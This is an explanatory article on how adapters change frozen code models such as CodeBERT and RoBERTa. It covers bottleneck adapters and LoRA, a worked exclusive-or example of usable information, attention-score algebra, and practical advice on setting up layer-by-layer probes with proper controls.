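# Probing and attention analysis of adapter-tuned code models

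## How code models, adapters, probes and attention maps work

An adapter is a small trainable module added to a language model whose own weights stay frozen. Many adapter studies use code models, which are transformer language models pre-trained wholly or partly on source code, and apply them to programming tasks such as summarizing a function in a sentence, finding duplicated code, and flagging a vulnerability. On many of these tasks, the adapted model does about as well as a copy with every weight retrained, although the adapter may hold less than one percent of the parameters.

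An adapter-tuned model's skill at a task may sit in the adapter, or the frozen model may already contain most of what the task needs, with the adapter only bringing it to where the output layer can use it. Researchers have often studied this question with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, and attention maps, which show how much weight each token gives to every other token. The frozen weights are the same with and without the adapter, so any difference between the two sets of measurements comes from the added parts. Full fine-tuning doesn't allow as clean a comparison because it changes the original weights.

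### A transformer layer at work on a short function

Take this Python function:

```python
def value_range(values):
    high = max(values)
    low = min(values)
    return high - low
```

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens such as `def`, `high`, `=` and `max`. For each token, the model adds an embedding for the token to an embedding for its position. The resulting vector, 768 numbers long in the models described below, is the token's first hidden state. Each of the 12 layers then computes an update and adds it to the hidden state. This running sum is called the residual stream.

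Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *GraphCodeBERT*, write the layer in two lines:

G = LN(MultiAttn(H) + H)

H′ = LN(FFN(G) + G)

H holds the hidden states that enter the layer, one row per token, and H′ holds those that leave it. LN is layer normalization, which rescales each state to a standard mean and spread. The "+ H" and "+ G" are the residual additions. These models normalize after each addition, so the residual stream is not exactly a running sum. Most recent models instead normalize the input to each block and do not normalize the sum between blocks.

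The attention part consists of several heads, 12 in this case. Each head uses three learned matrices to turn a token's state into a query, a key and a value, and combines them by the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

For the `high` in the last line of the function, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, including its own. It divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of dimensions in a key (768 / 12 = 64). The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Without the division, keys with many dimensions would produce large scores, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single token. The head's output for `high` is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by the attention weights.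 If the weight on the earlier `high`, in the second line, is large, then information that earlier layers have stored there, such as that the variable holds the result of a call to `max`, passes into the state of the later `high`.

Another learned matrix mixes the outputs of the 12 heads before the residual addition. The feed-forward block then widens each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity and narrows them back to 768.

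### RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and the decoder models

Three models with this architecture recur in the adapter literature, and they differ in their training data and training tasks. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) pre-trained RoBERTa on more than 160 gigabytes of English books, encyclopedia articles, news and web text. The training task was masked-token prediction, in which a random 15 percent of the tokens are hidden, usually behind a mask symbol, and the model predicts the originals from the text on both sides. RoBERTa is useful for studying adapters because it is not a code model. If an adapter makes it good at Java, it must have learned most of its Java through the adapter.

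Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced CodeBERT, which has the same architecture as the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa. They started from RoBERTa's weights and continued training on GitHub functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, about 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. One training objective was masked-token prediction. If `max` is hidden in the example, the model can use the name `high` on its left and the call to `min` a line below as clues. The other was replaced-token detection, in which a simple generator fills the hidden position with a plausible token, such as `sum`, and the model classifies every token as original or replaced. Two versions are public, one trained only on masked-token prediction and one on both objectives, so a result "for CodeBERT" may refer to either.

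GraphCodeBERT starts from CodeBERT's weights and adds data flow, a graph that links each variable to the variables its value comes from. In the example, edges run from `values` to `high` and to `low`, and from those two assignments to the uses in the last line. Guo and colleagues append the graph's variables to the input as extra tokens and block attention between two of them unless an edge joins them. They train the model to predict hidden edges and to match each variable in the graph to its token in the code. On a code-search benchmark, GraphCodeBERT modestly improved the mean reciprocal rank, a score that reaches 1 when the right function always comes first, from CodeBERT's 0.693 to 0.713.

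All three are encoders. Every code token can attend to tokens on both sides, and the output is a set of hidden states, not text. Recent adapter studies lean towards decoder-only code models. *One Model, Many Skills* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) counts CodeLlama, StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder among these. They train by predicting the next token, and a mask sets the attention weight on every later token to zero. They are also larger, from about a billion parameters into the tens of billions. For anyone reading hidden states, the mask matters more than the size, because an encoder's state at `max` can contain information about the `min` one line down, while a decoder's cannot. In a decoder, only the final token can attend to the whole function, whereas encoder studies usually use a special token at the start of the input to summarise the sequence.

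### The bottleneck adapter

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, brought adapters from computer vision to language models. They had in mind a cloud service that must handle a stream of customers' tasks without storing a full copy of the model for each. Their module, the bottleneck adapter, computes

adapter(h) = h + U · ReLU(D · h)

The matrix D projects the hidden state h down to a few dimensions, the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, U projects back up to full width, and the module adds the result to h. Both matrices start near zero, so at first the adapter passes h on almost unchanged and training begins from the frozen model's own behaviour. *Adapters* (2023), the paper for a widely used software library, writes the training as a minimization over the new parameters Φ alone, with the pre-trained parameters Θ held fixed:

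Φ* = argmin over Φ of Loss(data; Θ, Φ)

Using adapters, Houlsby and colleagues reached an average score of 80.0 on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapters added 3.6 percent more parameters per task.

The original design puts two adapters in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, both before the residual addition. It also retrains the layer-normalization parameters for each task, which slightly confounds comparisons between the model with and without its adapters. Later work settled on a single adapter after the feed-forward block. The survey *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024) reports that this performs about as well as the original design. Another variant, the parallel adapter, runs alongside a block instead of after it.

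With a hidden size of 768 and a bottleneck of 48, D and U have 768 × 48 = 36,864 weights each, and the biases add 48 + 768 = 816 parameters, for a total of 74,544 per adapter. A 12-layer model with one adapter per layer has 894,528 adapter parameters, which is about 0.7 percent of a 125-million-parameter model.

That percentage excludes any other components the task requires. An encoder cannot write summaries, so Saberi, Fard and Chen (2023), in *Utilization of Pre-trained Language Models for Adapter-based Knowledge Transfer in Software Engineering*, trained a decoder from scratch alongside their summarization adapters. The decoder had 47.8 million parameters, more than fifty times as many as the adapters. In such a set-up, some of the skill may well be in the decoder rather than in the adapters or the frozen model.

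### Language adapters and task adapters

*MAD-X* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) uses two kinds of bottleneck adapter. A language adapter trains on unlabelled text in one language by predicting masked tokens. A task adapter sits on top of it and trains on labelled examples of one task, while the language adapter, like the pretrained model, stays frozen. This split makes the adapters exchangeable. For example, one can train a task adapter to recognize names in English text, then replace the English language adapter with a Quechua one and run the same task adapter on Quechua.

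Their wiring differs slightly from the equation above. The module computes U · ReLU(D · h) + r, where r is the output of the feed-forward block and h is r after layer normalization. Anyone who records an adapter's input therefore needs to know whether they recorded r or h.

Language adapters are much larger. With the bottleneck size of 384 that Pfeiffer and colleagues chose, they have about 7.1 million parameters across 12 layers. The framework also has an invertible adapter at the embeddings, which adjusts the model to a new vocabulary and adds another 0.3 million parameters.

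Goel, Grover and Fard (2022), in *On The Cross-Modal Transfer from Natural Language to Code through Adapter Modules*, were the first to use adapters on code. They treated Java, Python and C/C++ as new languages, trained a language adapter for each inside frozen RoBERTa, and compared the results with CodeBERT. In their cloze tests, the model fills in a hidden token without any task training. It can choose any token in the vocabulary or, in a harder version meant to test meaning, only `max` or `min`. For clone detection (finding functions that do the same thing), they added task adapters and compared them with fully fine-tuned RoBERTa and CodeBERT.

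| Test | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with adapters | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, any token, Python (accuracy) | 54.49 | 74.35 | 83.34 |
| Cloze, any token, Java (accuracy) | 50.75 | 75.63 | 75.53 |
| Cloze, `max` or `min`, Python (accuracy) | 59.18 | 71.84 | 79.27 |
| Cloze, `max` or `min`, Java (accuracy) | 59.75 | 71.78 | 91.08 |
| Clone detection, Java (F1) | 95.96 | 96.61 | 96.65 |
| Clone detection, C/C++ (average precision) | 81.52 | 82.40 | 86.48 |

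The adapters clearly taught a model of English something about code, but it is harder to say how much. The best adapters on the any-token test had trained on the same collection of functions that the test uses, CodeSearchNet, though on different splits. On the `max` or `min` test, the best adapters had trained on another collection, CodeNet, where those two words are far more common, yet in Java they still scored 19 points below CodeBERT. These results may mean that the adapters learned a language's vocabulary and idiom more fully than what its programs compute. The clone-detection scores for Java are too close together to show any difference.

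### LoRA, and what is in use now

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) modifies an existing weight matrix, whereas a bottleneck adapter inserts a new step. Where the frozen model computes W·x, the adapted model computes W·x + B·A·x. A and B are thin trained matrices, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B have 12,288 parameters in total, compared with 589,824 in W. Because there is no nonlinearity between A and B, their product BA can be added to W after training, which gives a model with the same architecture as the original. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged this way because of its ReLU, so it stays in the network as a separate part with its own units. LoRA is often applied to the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, so it can change a head's attention directly.

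The term "adapter" is used loosely. *Adapters* applies it to any method that trains few parameters and keeps them modular, including LoRA, so a finding about one kind of adapter may not hold for another.

Both designs are still used on code models. Akli and colleagues compared serial adapters (the bottleneck kind, two per layer), parallel adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors to the keys and values of attention. They trained one shared module for four code-analysis tasks on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Serial adapters were the most dependable, and LoRA did especially well at code search. In *Analysis of AdvFusion*, Esmaeili, Seddik and colleagues (2025) tested plain bottleneck task adapters, LoRA, Compacter (a more compressed adapter) and AdapterFusion (which blends the outputs of several language adapters) on CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.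 For code generation, the plain task adapter beat LoRA and the other methods on several of the models.

### Probes and attention maps

A probe is a small classifier, usually a single linear layer, trained to predict some property of the input from the model's hidden states. To build one for syntax, a researcher runs many functions through the model, saves each token's 768 numbers at one layer, such as layer 6, and labels every token with its role in the program's syntax tree. In the example, `high` is a variable name and `return` is a keyword. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model's. If the probe predicts the roles of tokens in unseen functions well, those roles are readable at layer 6. Repeating this at every layer shows where they become readable. Saberi and colleagues probed adapted models this way for code length, control-flow complexity and syntax, with mixed results.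 Feng and colleagues also use "probing" in a different sense, for the cloze test, which relies on the model's own predictions instead of an extra classifier.

An attention map is the table of attention weights that one head produces for one input. For a function of 30 tokens, it has 30 rows and 30 columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the weight that token i gives to token j. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 tables per input. In `value_range`, one could compare how much weight the `high` in the last line gives to the `high` in the second line with and without the adapter. Each row sums to one, so an increase in one weight means a decrease elsewhere in the row. The table also omits the value vectors. A head can give a token most of its weight and still pass on very little from it if that token's value vector is close to zero.

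## What an adapter can change inside a frozen model

This short Python function has a bug:

```python
def first_line(path):
    f = open(path)
    return f.readline()
```

Suppose a frozen code model misses bugs in code that opens a file and never closes it, and the same model with trained adapters catches them. Where the new skill is located depends on how location is defined, and studies of adapted models sometimes measure one kind of location but report it as another.

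### Three meanings of "where"

If a probe can predict from the hidden states at layer 6 whether a function closes its file, that property is readable at layer 6. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a good probe score shows that the states correlate with the property, not that the model uses it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' states.

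"Where" can also mean the weights that training changed, which are known without an experiment. They are the adapters, any new output layer or decoder, and any layer-normalization parameters that the design retrains.

People usually want to know which parts the task needs, meaning the parts whose removal hurts performance more than a matched random removal does. These are not always the parts that were trained. Houlsby and colleagues observed that some of their adapters influenced the network more than others, so a trained adapter may be almost unnecessary. The task may also depend on a frozen attention head that carries information from `open` to the end of the function, although nobody trained that head to find bugs.

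Readers of probing results can also confuse weights with activations. Saberi and colleagues describe a probing task as a test of whether a property is "encoded in the PLM's weights" (PLM stands for pre-trained language model), but their probes read hidden states. A hidden state is the network's response to one input, and a probe predicts facts about that input, such as that `first_line` has no call to `close`. The rule that programs should close their files is the same for every input, so a probe has no varying label to predict. Knowledge of such a rule is stored in the weights and affects the hidden states only through how the weights process particular programs. If probe accuracy rises after an adapter is inserted, the adapter has changed the states in a way that helps the probe, but the rise doesn't establish whether the adapter's weights store a rule about files.

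### An adapter adds no information about its input

Once training is over, an adapter is a fixed function: the same state always produces the same output. This puts a limit on what it can do. Write I(Y; H) for the mutual information between a label Y and the hidden state H, which is the number of bits by which knowing H reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality then holds for any function a:

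I(Y; a(H)) ≤ I(Y; H)

An adapter computes its output a(h) from the state h, so a(h) contains no information that isn't already in h. But an adapter can lose information. For example, if the state is a single number and the adapter computes h − ReLU(h), every positive number becomes zero.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied the inequality to the whole of BERT, the encoder on which RoBERTa is based. The experiments used multilingual BERT, but the argument doesn't depend on the version. BERT's states are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its syntax than the sentence does. If no two sentences share a state, the sentence can be recovered from its state, so both contain the same amount of information about its syntax. Pimentel and colleagues considered this assumption mild because the space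 of possible states is vastly larger than the set of sentences. A perfect probe would then find the same information at every layer, with or without adapters, and they took this as a challenge to probing in general.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in decoder-only models, different prompts lead to different last-token states with probability one. They treat the squared distance between any two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random initialization has probability zero of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, then show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set. In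 billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no collisions. Their algorithm SIPIT reconstructs a prompt from its states by trying vocabulary tokens at each position until the state matches.

The proof requires smooth activations such as GELU, which excludes bottleneck adapters with a ReLU, and it covers decoders but not encoders such as CodeBERT. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), a later analysis, also excludes gradient clipping and low-precision training, both of which are common. The data-processing inequality holds without any of these conditions, which matter only for the stronger claim that the frozen states already contain everything in the text.

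An adapter can add information to one token's state that other tokens' states already contained. For example, an adapter in layer 3 can change where a layer-4 head attends, and so add information about `open` to the state of `return`, where the frozen model had left it out or represented it only weakly. A probe that reads only `return` may then improve a great deal, even though the information isn't new to the network.

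A model's hidden states can also contain information that is hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that a decoder model's hidden states determine its input text, and that the difficulty is computing the text efficiently. An adapter can reduce that difficulty.

### An adapter that computes exclusive-or

Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The first is 1 if a function opens a file and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the function closes a file and 0 if it doesn't. All four combinations are equally common. A crude bug detector flags functions that do exactly one of the two, so it computes the exclusive-or of h₁ and h₂.

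No linear probe classifies all four (h₁, h₂) pairs correctly. A linear probe computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b and predicts "bug" when the result is positive. Flagging (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Not flagging (0, 0) and (1, 1) requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0 and contradict the first sum. Accuracy is therefore at most 75 percent. A probe that flags h₁ + h₂ > 0.5 reaches this, misclassifying only (1, 1).

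Now insert a bottleneck adapter with one hidden unit. The unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), and the adapter adds −2 times this value to the first coordinate:

h₁′ = h₁ − 2 · ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), h₂′ = h₂

| h₁ (opens) | h₂ (closes) | Hidden unit | Added to h₁ | New state | Sum of new state | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
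| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the two coordinates now equals the exclusive-or, so a linear probe that flags a sum above 0.5 is right every time. The adapter has added no information about the label, because the old states already determined it completely. The four new states are also still distinct, so one can recover the old state from the new.

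Without the ReLU, the adapter would be linear, and a linear probe on its output would be equivalent to some linear probe on its input, with the same ceiling of 75 percent. LoRA has this limitation at the matrix it modifies, because its update B·A·x is linear in x. A linear probe on that matrix's output can't recover anything that a linear probe on x couldn't. Any improvement with LoRA has to come through the nonlinear steps that follow, such as the softmax and the feed-forward block.

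### Usable information

The quantity that grew in the example is usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined. They fix a class V of allowed predictors, for example all logistic classifiers, and measure how well the best of them can do:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

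Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the correct label given input X, and ∅ means no input. Processing the input can't increase usable information if V contains every possible function, because usable information is then the same as mutual information, but it can if V is smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decipher it. For a reader with realistic computing power, the message is nearly useless until someone decrypts it.

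In the exclusive-or example, the best logistic probe on the original state assigns a probability of one half to every case, because the four cases pull its weights in directions that cancel out. Its loss is one bit, the same as with no input, so the usable information is zero. After the adapter, a steep enough probe on the sum brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is one bit. A probe on the original state can still reach 75 percent accuracy, because accuracy counts the three correct answers and ignores confidence. The loss in bits penalizes a confident error on (1, 1) enough to cancel any gain on the other three cases. Two papers may therefore disagree about whether a property was readable before adaptation if one reports accuracy and the other reports bits.

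Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Conditional probing* that ordinary probing estimates usable information if one scores the probe by this loss. To measure what a representation adds to a baseline, they train one probe on the two concatenated and another on the baseline concatenated with a vector of zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. Using RoBERTa's input embeddings as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings stayed accessible deep into the network, although plain probing had suggested that it faded. The same method works for adapters, with the frozen model's state as the baseline and the adapted state as the added representation. In the exclusive-or example, the difference is one bit.

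Whether an adapter has made information available depends on V, the family of probes used to read it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two representations can look different under a restrictive choice of V and identical under a more flexible one. The states before and after the exclusive-or adapter are an example. A small nonlinear network can convert either set into the other, but no linear map takes the new states back to the old ones. A linear map that leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) in place must also leave (−1, 1) in place, so it can't return that state to (1, 1). A claim that an adapter made syntax available at layer 8 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe.

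### The write has few dimensions

A bottleneck adapter adds the term U · ReLU(D · h) to the hidden state. This term is the adapter's write. Each hidden unit of the adapter contributes one column of U, multiplied by the unit's activation. The write for any token of any program is therefore a weighted sum of the same columns, so it lies in the column space of U. With a bottleneck of 48, this space has at most 48 dimensions, out of the hidden state's 768. For the exclusive-or adapter, it is a single line, the h₁ axis.

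He, Ma and colleagues make the same argument about prefix tuning in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021). In prefix tuning, every change to a head's output combines the same few trained vectors, and they compare the number of those vectors to an adapter's bottleneck size. An adapter's input is just as restricted, because its output depends on h only through the 48 numbers in D · h. Different pairs of D and U can compute the same adapter. For instance, doubling a unit's input weights and bias and halving its column in U changes neither the adapter's output nor the column space of U.

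The bound applies to the write at the point where it enters the network. An output bias, if the adapter has one, adds the same vector to every write, which shifts the space without adding dimensions. In RoBERTa and its relatives, layer normalization then divides each state by its own standard deviation. The resulting change includes a rescaled copy of the original state, so it can fall outside the column space. Later frozen blocks are nonlinear and spread the change further.

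Researchers can use the bound to check their recordings. If they collect the writes for several thousand tokens as the rows of a matrix, the matrix should have rank at most 48, or 49 with an output bias. A clearly higher rank suggests that they recorded the state in the wrong place.

Pfeiffer and colleagues stack a task adapter on a language adapter. The task adapter takes the language adapter's output as its input, but adds its update to the feed-forward block's output instead of to the language adapter's output. They chose this design because it worked better in early experiments. The language adapter's update, which may have 384 dimensions, therefore reaches the rest of the network only through the task adapter. If the task adapter has a bottleneck of 48, the two adapters together can change the layer's output in at most 48 dimensions, so a probe on that output can miss much of what the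 language adapter computed.

### First-layer attention does not change

The queries and keys in the first layer come from the token embeddings and frozen matrices. A bottleneck adapter acts only after that layer's attention, so for a given input the first layer's attention weights are identical with and without it, and differences can appear only from layer 2 onward. Comparing the first-layer weights is therefore a convenient test. If they differ by more than rounding error, then dropout (the random zeroing of activations during training) was still on, the two runs received different tokens, or something before the attention changed.

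Some designs do change what comes before it. The invertible adapters of Pfeiffer and colleagues act on the embeddings. They split each embedding into halves e₁ and e₂ and compute

o₁ = e₁ + F(e₂), o₂ = e₂ + G(o₁)

where F and G are small bottleneck networks. Subtracting G(o₁) from o₂ and then F(e₂) from o₁ recovers the embedding exactly, so this step loses no information, but the first layer now receives different vectors. Saberi and colleagues trained their language adapters in this configuration, so first-layer attention can change in those models. Most recent decoders have a layer normalization in front of the first attention, and retraining its parameters would have a similar effect.

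LoRA and prefix tuning act directly on attention. LoRA on the query matrices changes the queries from the first layer on. In prefix tuning, the trained keys take a share of each token's attention from the original keys, which He and colleagues write as λ. In the first layer, this multiplies the weight on each original token by 1 − λ, so the ratios between those weights stay the same.

### How a write reaches later attention

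With bottleneck adapters, heads in later layers also keep their frozen query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K. Their attention changes only because their inputs do. Let q_i be the query of token i and k_j the key of token j in the frozen model, and let δ_i and δ_j be the changes in those tokens' states as they enter the attention. In RoBERTa-style models, one has to measure δ after layer normalization. By the last layer, it includes the writes of all earlier adapters and the frozen network's reactions to them. Before the division by √d_k, the new score is

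(q_i + W_Q δ_i) · (k_j + W_K δ_j) = q_i · k_j + (W_Q δ_i) · k_j + q_i · (W_K δ_j) + (W_Q δ_i) · (W_K δ_j)

When an adapter changes both the query and the key, the frozen score q_i · k_j gains three terms: the dot product of the query's change with the original key, that of the original query with the key's change, and that of the two changes.

A small example shows how much the joint term can matter. Suppose a head at the `f` in the last line of `first_line` divides its attention between `open` and `path`, and both have a frozen score of 8. With 64-dimensional keys, √d_k is 8, so both scaled scores are 1 and each token gets half the attention. If an adapter changes the state of `open` so that q_i · (W_K δ_j) = 8, the scaled score for `open` becomes 2 and its weight rises to 0.73. If the adapter also changes the query in a direction orthogonal to both frozen keys, and the joint term adds another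 8, the scaled score becomes 3 and the weight 0.88. The query change would have had no effect by itself, so an experiment that undoes one change at a time won't give each a separate share of the result.

If δ_j is the same for every token, both terms that contain W_K δ_j add the same amount to all of token i's scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so only the change in the query can affect the attention weights.

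The frozen matrices also limit which changes to the hidden states can affect a head's attention. W_Q and W_K each project 768 dimensions to 64, so each has a null space of at least 704 dimensions. A change that lies in both null spaces leaves the head's attention weights exactly as they were. To redirect a head, a bottleneck adapter has to change the hidden states in directions outside at least one of these null spaces, and it can't change how the head matches queries to keys, which was fixed in pre-training. When an adapted model's `return` starts attending to `open`, it is because the adapter changed the hidden states that the frozen matrices take as input. LoRA on the query matrix can change the matching itself.

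## How to set up a layer-by-layer probe of an adapted model

To find out what an adapter changed, a researcher trains a probe at every layer of the model, with and without the adapter, and compares the two layer curves (probe accuracy plotted against layer). The curves may differ because of what the adapter learned, but they may also differ because the two runs recorded different kinds of state, because the training data contained near-copies of the test functions, or by chance. Most of the set-up work goes into ruling out these other causes.

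### The property and its labels

A probe needs a property that varies between inputs, preferably one that a tool can label automatically. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, built four such tasks from Java methods, with 10,000 examples per task and equal numbers in every class. Take this method:

```java
int countLong(String[] words) {
    int n = 0;
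    for (String w : words) {
        if (w.length() > 8) n++;
    }
    return n;
}
```

The length task sorts methods by token count into five bins (0 to 50 tokens, 50 to 100, and so on). This method has 40 tokens, so it goes in the first bin. The complexity task uses ten classes, from 0 to 9, for cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a method. This is usually calculated as the number of decision points plus one, which gives 3 here because the loop and the `if` are both decision points. Because the labels start at 0, the tool used for labeling probably leaves out the extra one and would label this method 2.

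In the invalid-type task, the probe classifies each method as intact or altered. Altered methods have neighbouring letters swapped in the names of some data types, so that `int` might become `nit`. In the fourth task, the probe predicts which of 20 types a token's node in the syntax tree has.

They ran linear probes on BERT, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERTa, a smaller code model with six layers. The table gives accuracies in percent.

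| Task | Chance | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 20 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 70.35 | 71.10 |
| Syntax-tree node tags | 5 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 92.55 | 85.50 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 40.80 | 46.70 |
| Invalid types | 50 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 90.10 | 97.20 |

BERT was trained on English, yet it came first on length and second on both node tags and complexity. Invalid types was the only task on which all the code models beat it. GraphCodeBERT's probe did better on that task with 100 training examples than BERT's did with 10,000. Karmakar and Robbes suspected that the code models had learned less about code than expected, and doubted that BERT had learned much about it. The tasks may also need little knowledge of code. A probe can make a good first estimate of complexity from a state that roughly records how often `if` and `for`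 occur, and a model of English can provide that.

Karmakar and Robbes extended their earlier work to 15 tasks and eight code models in *INSPECT* (2023). They left out simple getters and setters, which made the complexity task harder. BERT scored 34.6 percent on that task, behind CodeBERT (39.5) and GraphCodeBERT (36.8) but ahead of the other six code models. Over all 15 tasks, BERT still ranked above three of the eight code models.

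These results show that accuracy means little by itself in adapter studies. A score of 43 percent on the 2021 complexity task would put RoBERTa with a Java adapter far above chance, but BERT scored almost the same without any training on code.

Two details of the labels are worth copying. Equal class sizes prevent a probe from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. In a task from Troshin and Chirkova's suite, which asks whether a variable has been declared, a probe that always gives the same answer can be right 90 percent of the time. Karmakar and Robbes also chose exact classes over regression for complexity, because longer methods tend to be more complex and a regression probe could do deceptively well by predicting high values for all long methods. Exact classes reduce this problem but don't remove it.

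### Four models to compare

At least four versions of the model are useful: the frozen model, the frozen model with the trained adapter, the frozen model with a random adapter, and a copy with every weight fine-tuned on the same task data.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Frozen and trained adapter | Inserting the trained adapter made the property more or less readable |
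| Trained and random adapter | The change depends on what the adapter learned, and not just on the size of its writes |
| Frozen and random adapter | The curve is sensitive to arbitrary disturbance |
| Trained adapter and full fine-tuning | Learning the task through an adapter affects the property differently from learning it with all weights |
| Frozen and full fine-tuning | Training on the task changes the property's readability when every weight can move |

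A newly initialized bottleneck adapter is useless as a random control because it leaves the model almost unchanged. A new LoRA module usually changes nothing, because its B matrix starts at zero. A better control is an adapter with random D and U, where U is rescaled in each layer so that the average length of the writes matches the trained adapter's. Even this random adapter can raise probe accuracy, because a ReLU applied to random combinations of the state sometimes produces a feature that a linear probe could not compute on its own.

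Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, illustrate why a study should also probe the frozen model. They trained LoRA modules on decoder models to predict properties of materials and then probed every layer. Probes on middle layers predicted the band gap, an electronic property, at least about as accurately as the models' own text output. Because they recorded hidden states only with the LoRA modules loaded, the result shows that the adapted models contain this information in readable form, but not whether the frozen models already did.

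A single trained adapter is also only one sample, since results can vary with the random seed. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained LoRA modules for the same purpose from three random seeds and measured how much each changed the AUC of existing probes. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The median change differed between seeds by at most 0.024, so a difference of that size between two adapters trained on different tasks could come from the seeds alone.

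### Where in the layer to record

If a layer has one bottleneck adapter after its feed-forward block, a researcher can record three states: the block's output before the adapter, the same output after the adapter adds its update, and the layer's output after the residual addition and, in RoBERTa-style models, layer normalization.

The full output is the best choice for the main curve because all four models have it and the next layer takes it as input. The other two states leave out whatever the residual stream already contained, so a probe on them may miss a property that is easy to read from the full output. Comparing those two states can still show what one adapter does to its block's output.

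The state before the layer-6 adapter already reflects the adapters in layers 1 to 5, so it differs from the frozen model's state at the same point. In layer 1, the state before the adapter should match the frozen model's to within rounding error if nothing earlier was retrained, so comparing them is a convenient way to check the recording code. To measure the layer-6 adapter's contribution to the full output, one can switch off only that adapter and record layer 6 again.

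In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the recording point affects probe accuracy. In nine decoder language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, they compared probes on the final layer's residual stream with probes at 60 percent of the depth. Reading the residual stream at 60 percent depth gained about half a point of accuracy on average, while reading the normalized input to the feed-forward block at that depth gained 2.4 points. A study that recorded the frozen and adapted models at different points could easily report a gap of that size as an effect of the adapter.

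Software libraries can introduce such a mismatch unnoticed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked the list of hidden states that Hugging Face returns for Qwen2 and Llama models. The first entry is the embedding output, so treating entry 0 as the first layer's output shifts every layer by one. Only the last entry has passed through the model's final normalization, so a jump at the end of a decoder's layer curve may come from that step.

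### Which tokens to read

For a property of a single token, such as its node type, the probe reads that token's state. A property of a whole function requires one vector per function, which researchers have obtained in several ways. In *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes used the state of the special token at the start of the input for most tasks. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens except special tokens and padding. Duan, who worked with decoders, used the state of the last token of the prompt.

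Probing only the start token of an adapted encoder can be misleading. RoBERTa's pre-training has no objective that trains this token to summarize the sequence. If the task's output layer reads the start token, training the adapter tends to move relevant information there. A probe on the start token then improves even if the other tokens already held that information in readable form. It helps to probe the average over tokens as well. A gain only at the start token suggests that the information moved, while a gain in both suggests that it became easier to read.

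### The probe and its regularization

A linear probe is the usual first choice. Karmakar and Robbes argue that a probe with its own hidden layer may learn to solve the task itself, which would make its accuracy less informative about the model. A nonlinear probe is still useful as a second step, because comparing the two shows whether an adapter made a property available or only made it linearly decodable, as the exclusive-or adapter did. Venugopal and colleagues found the same pattern for band gap with a linear probe and two small neural networks. Control tasks, which have randomly assigned labels, measure how much a probe can memorize.

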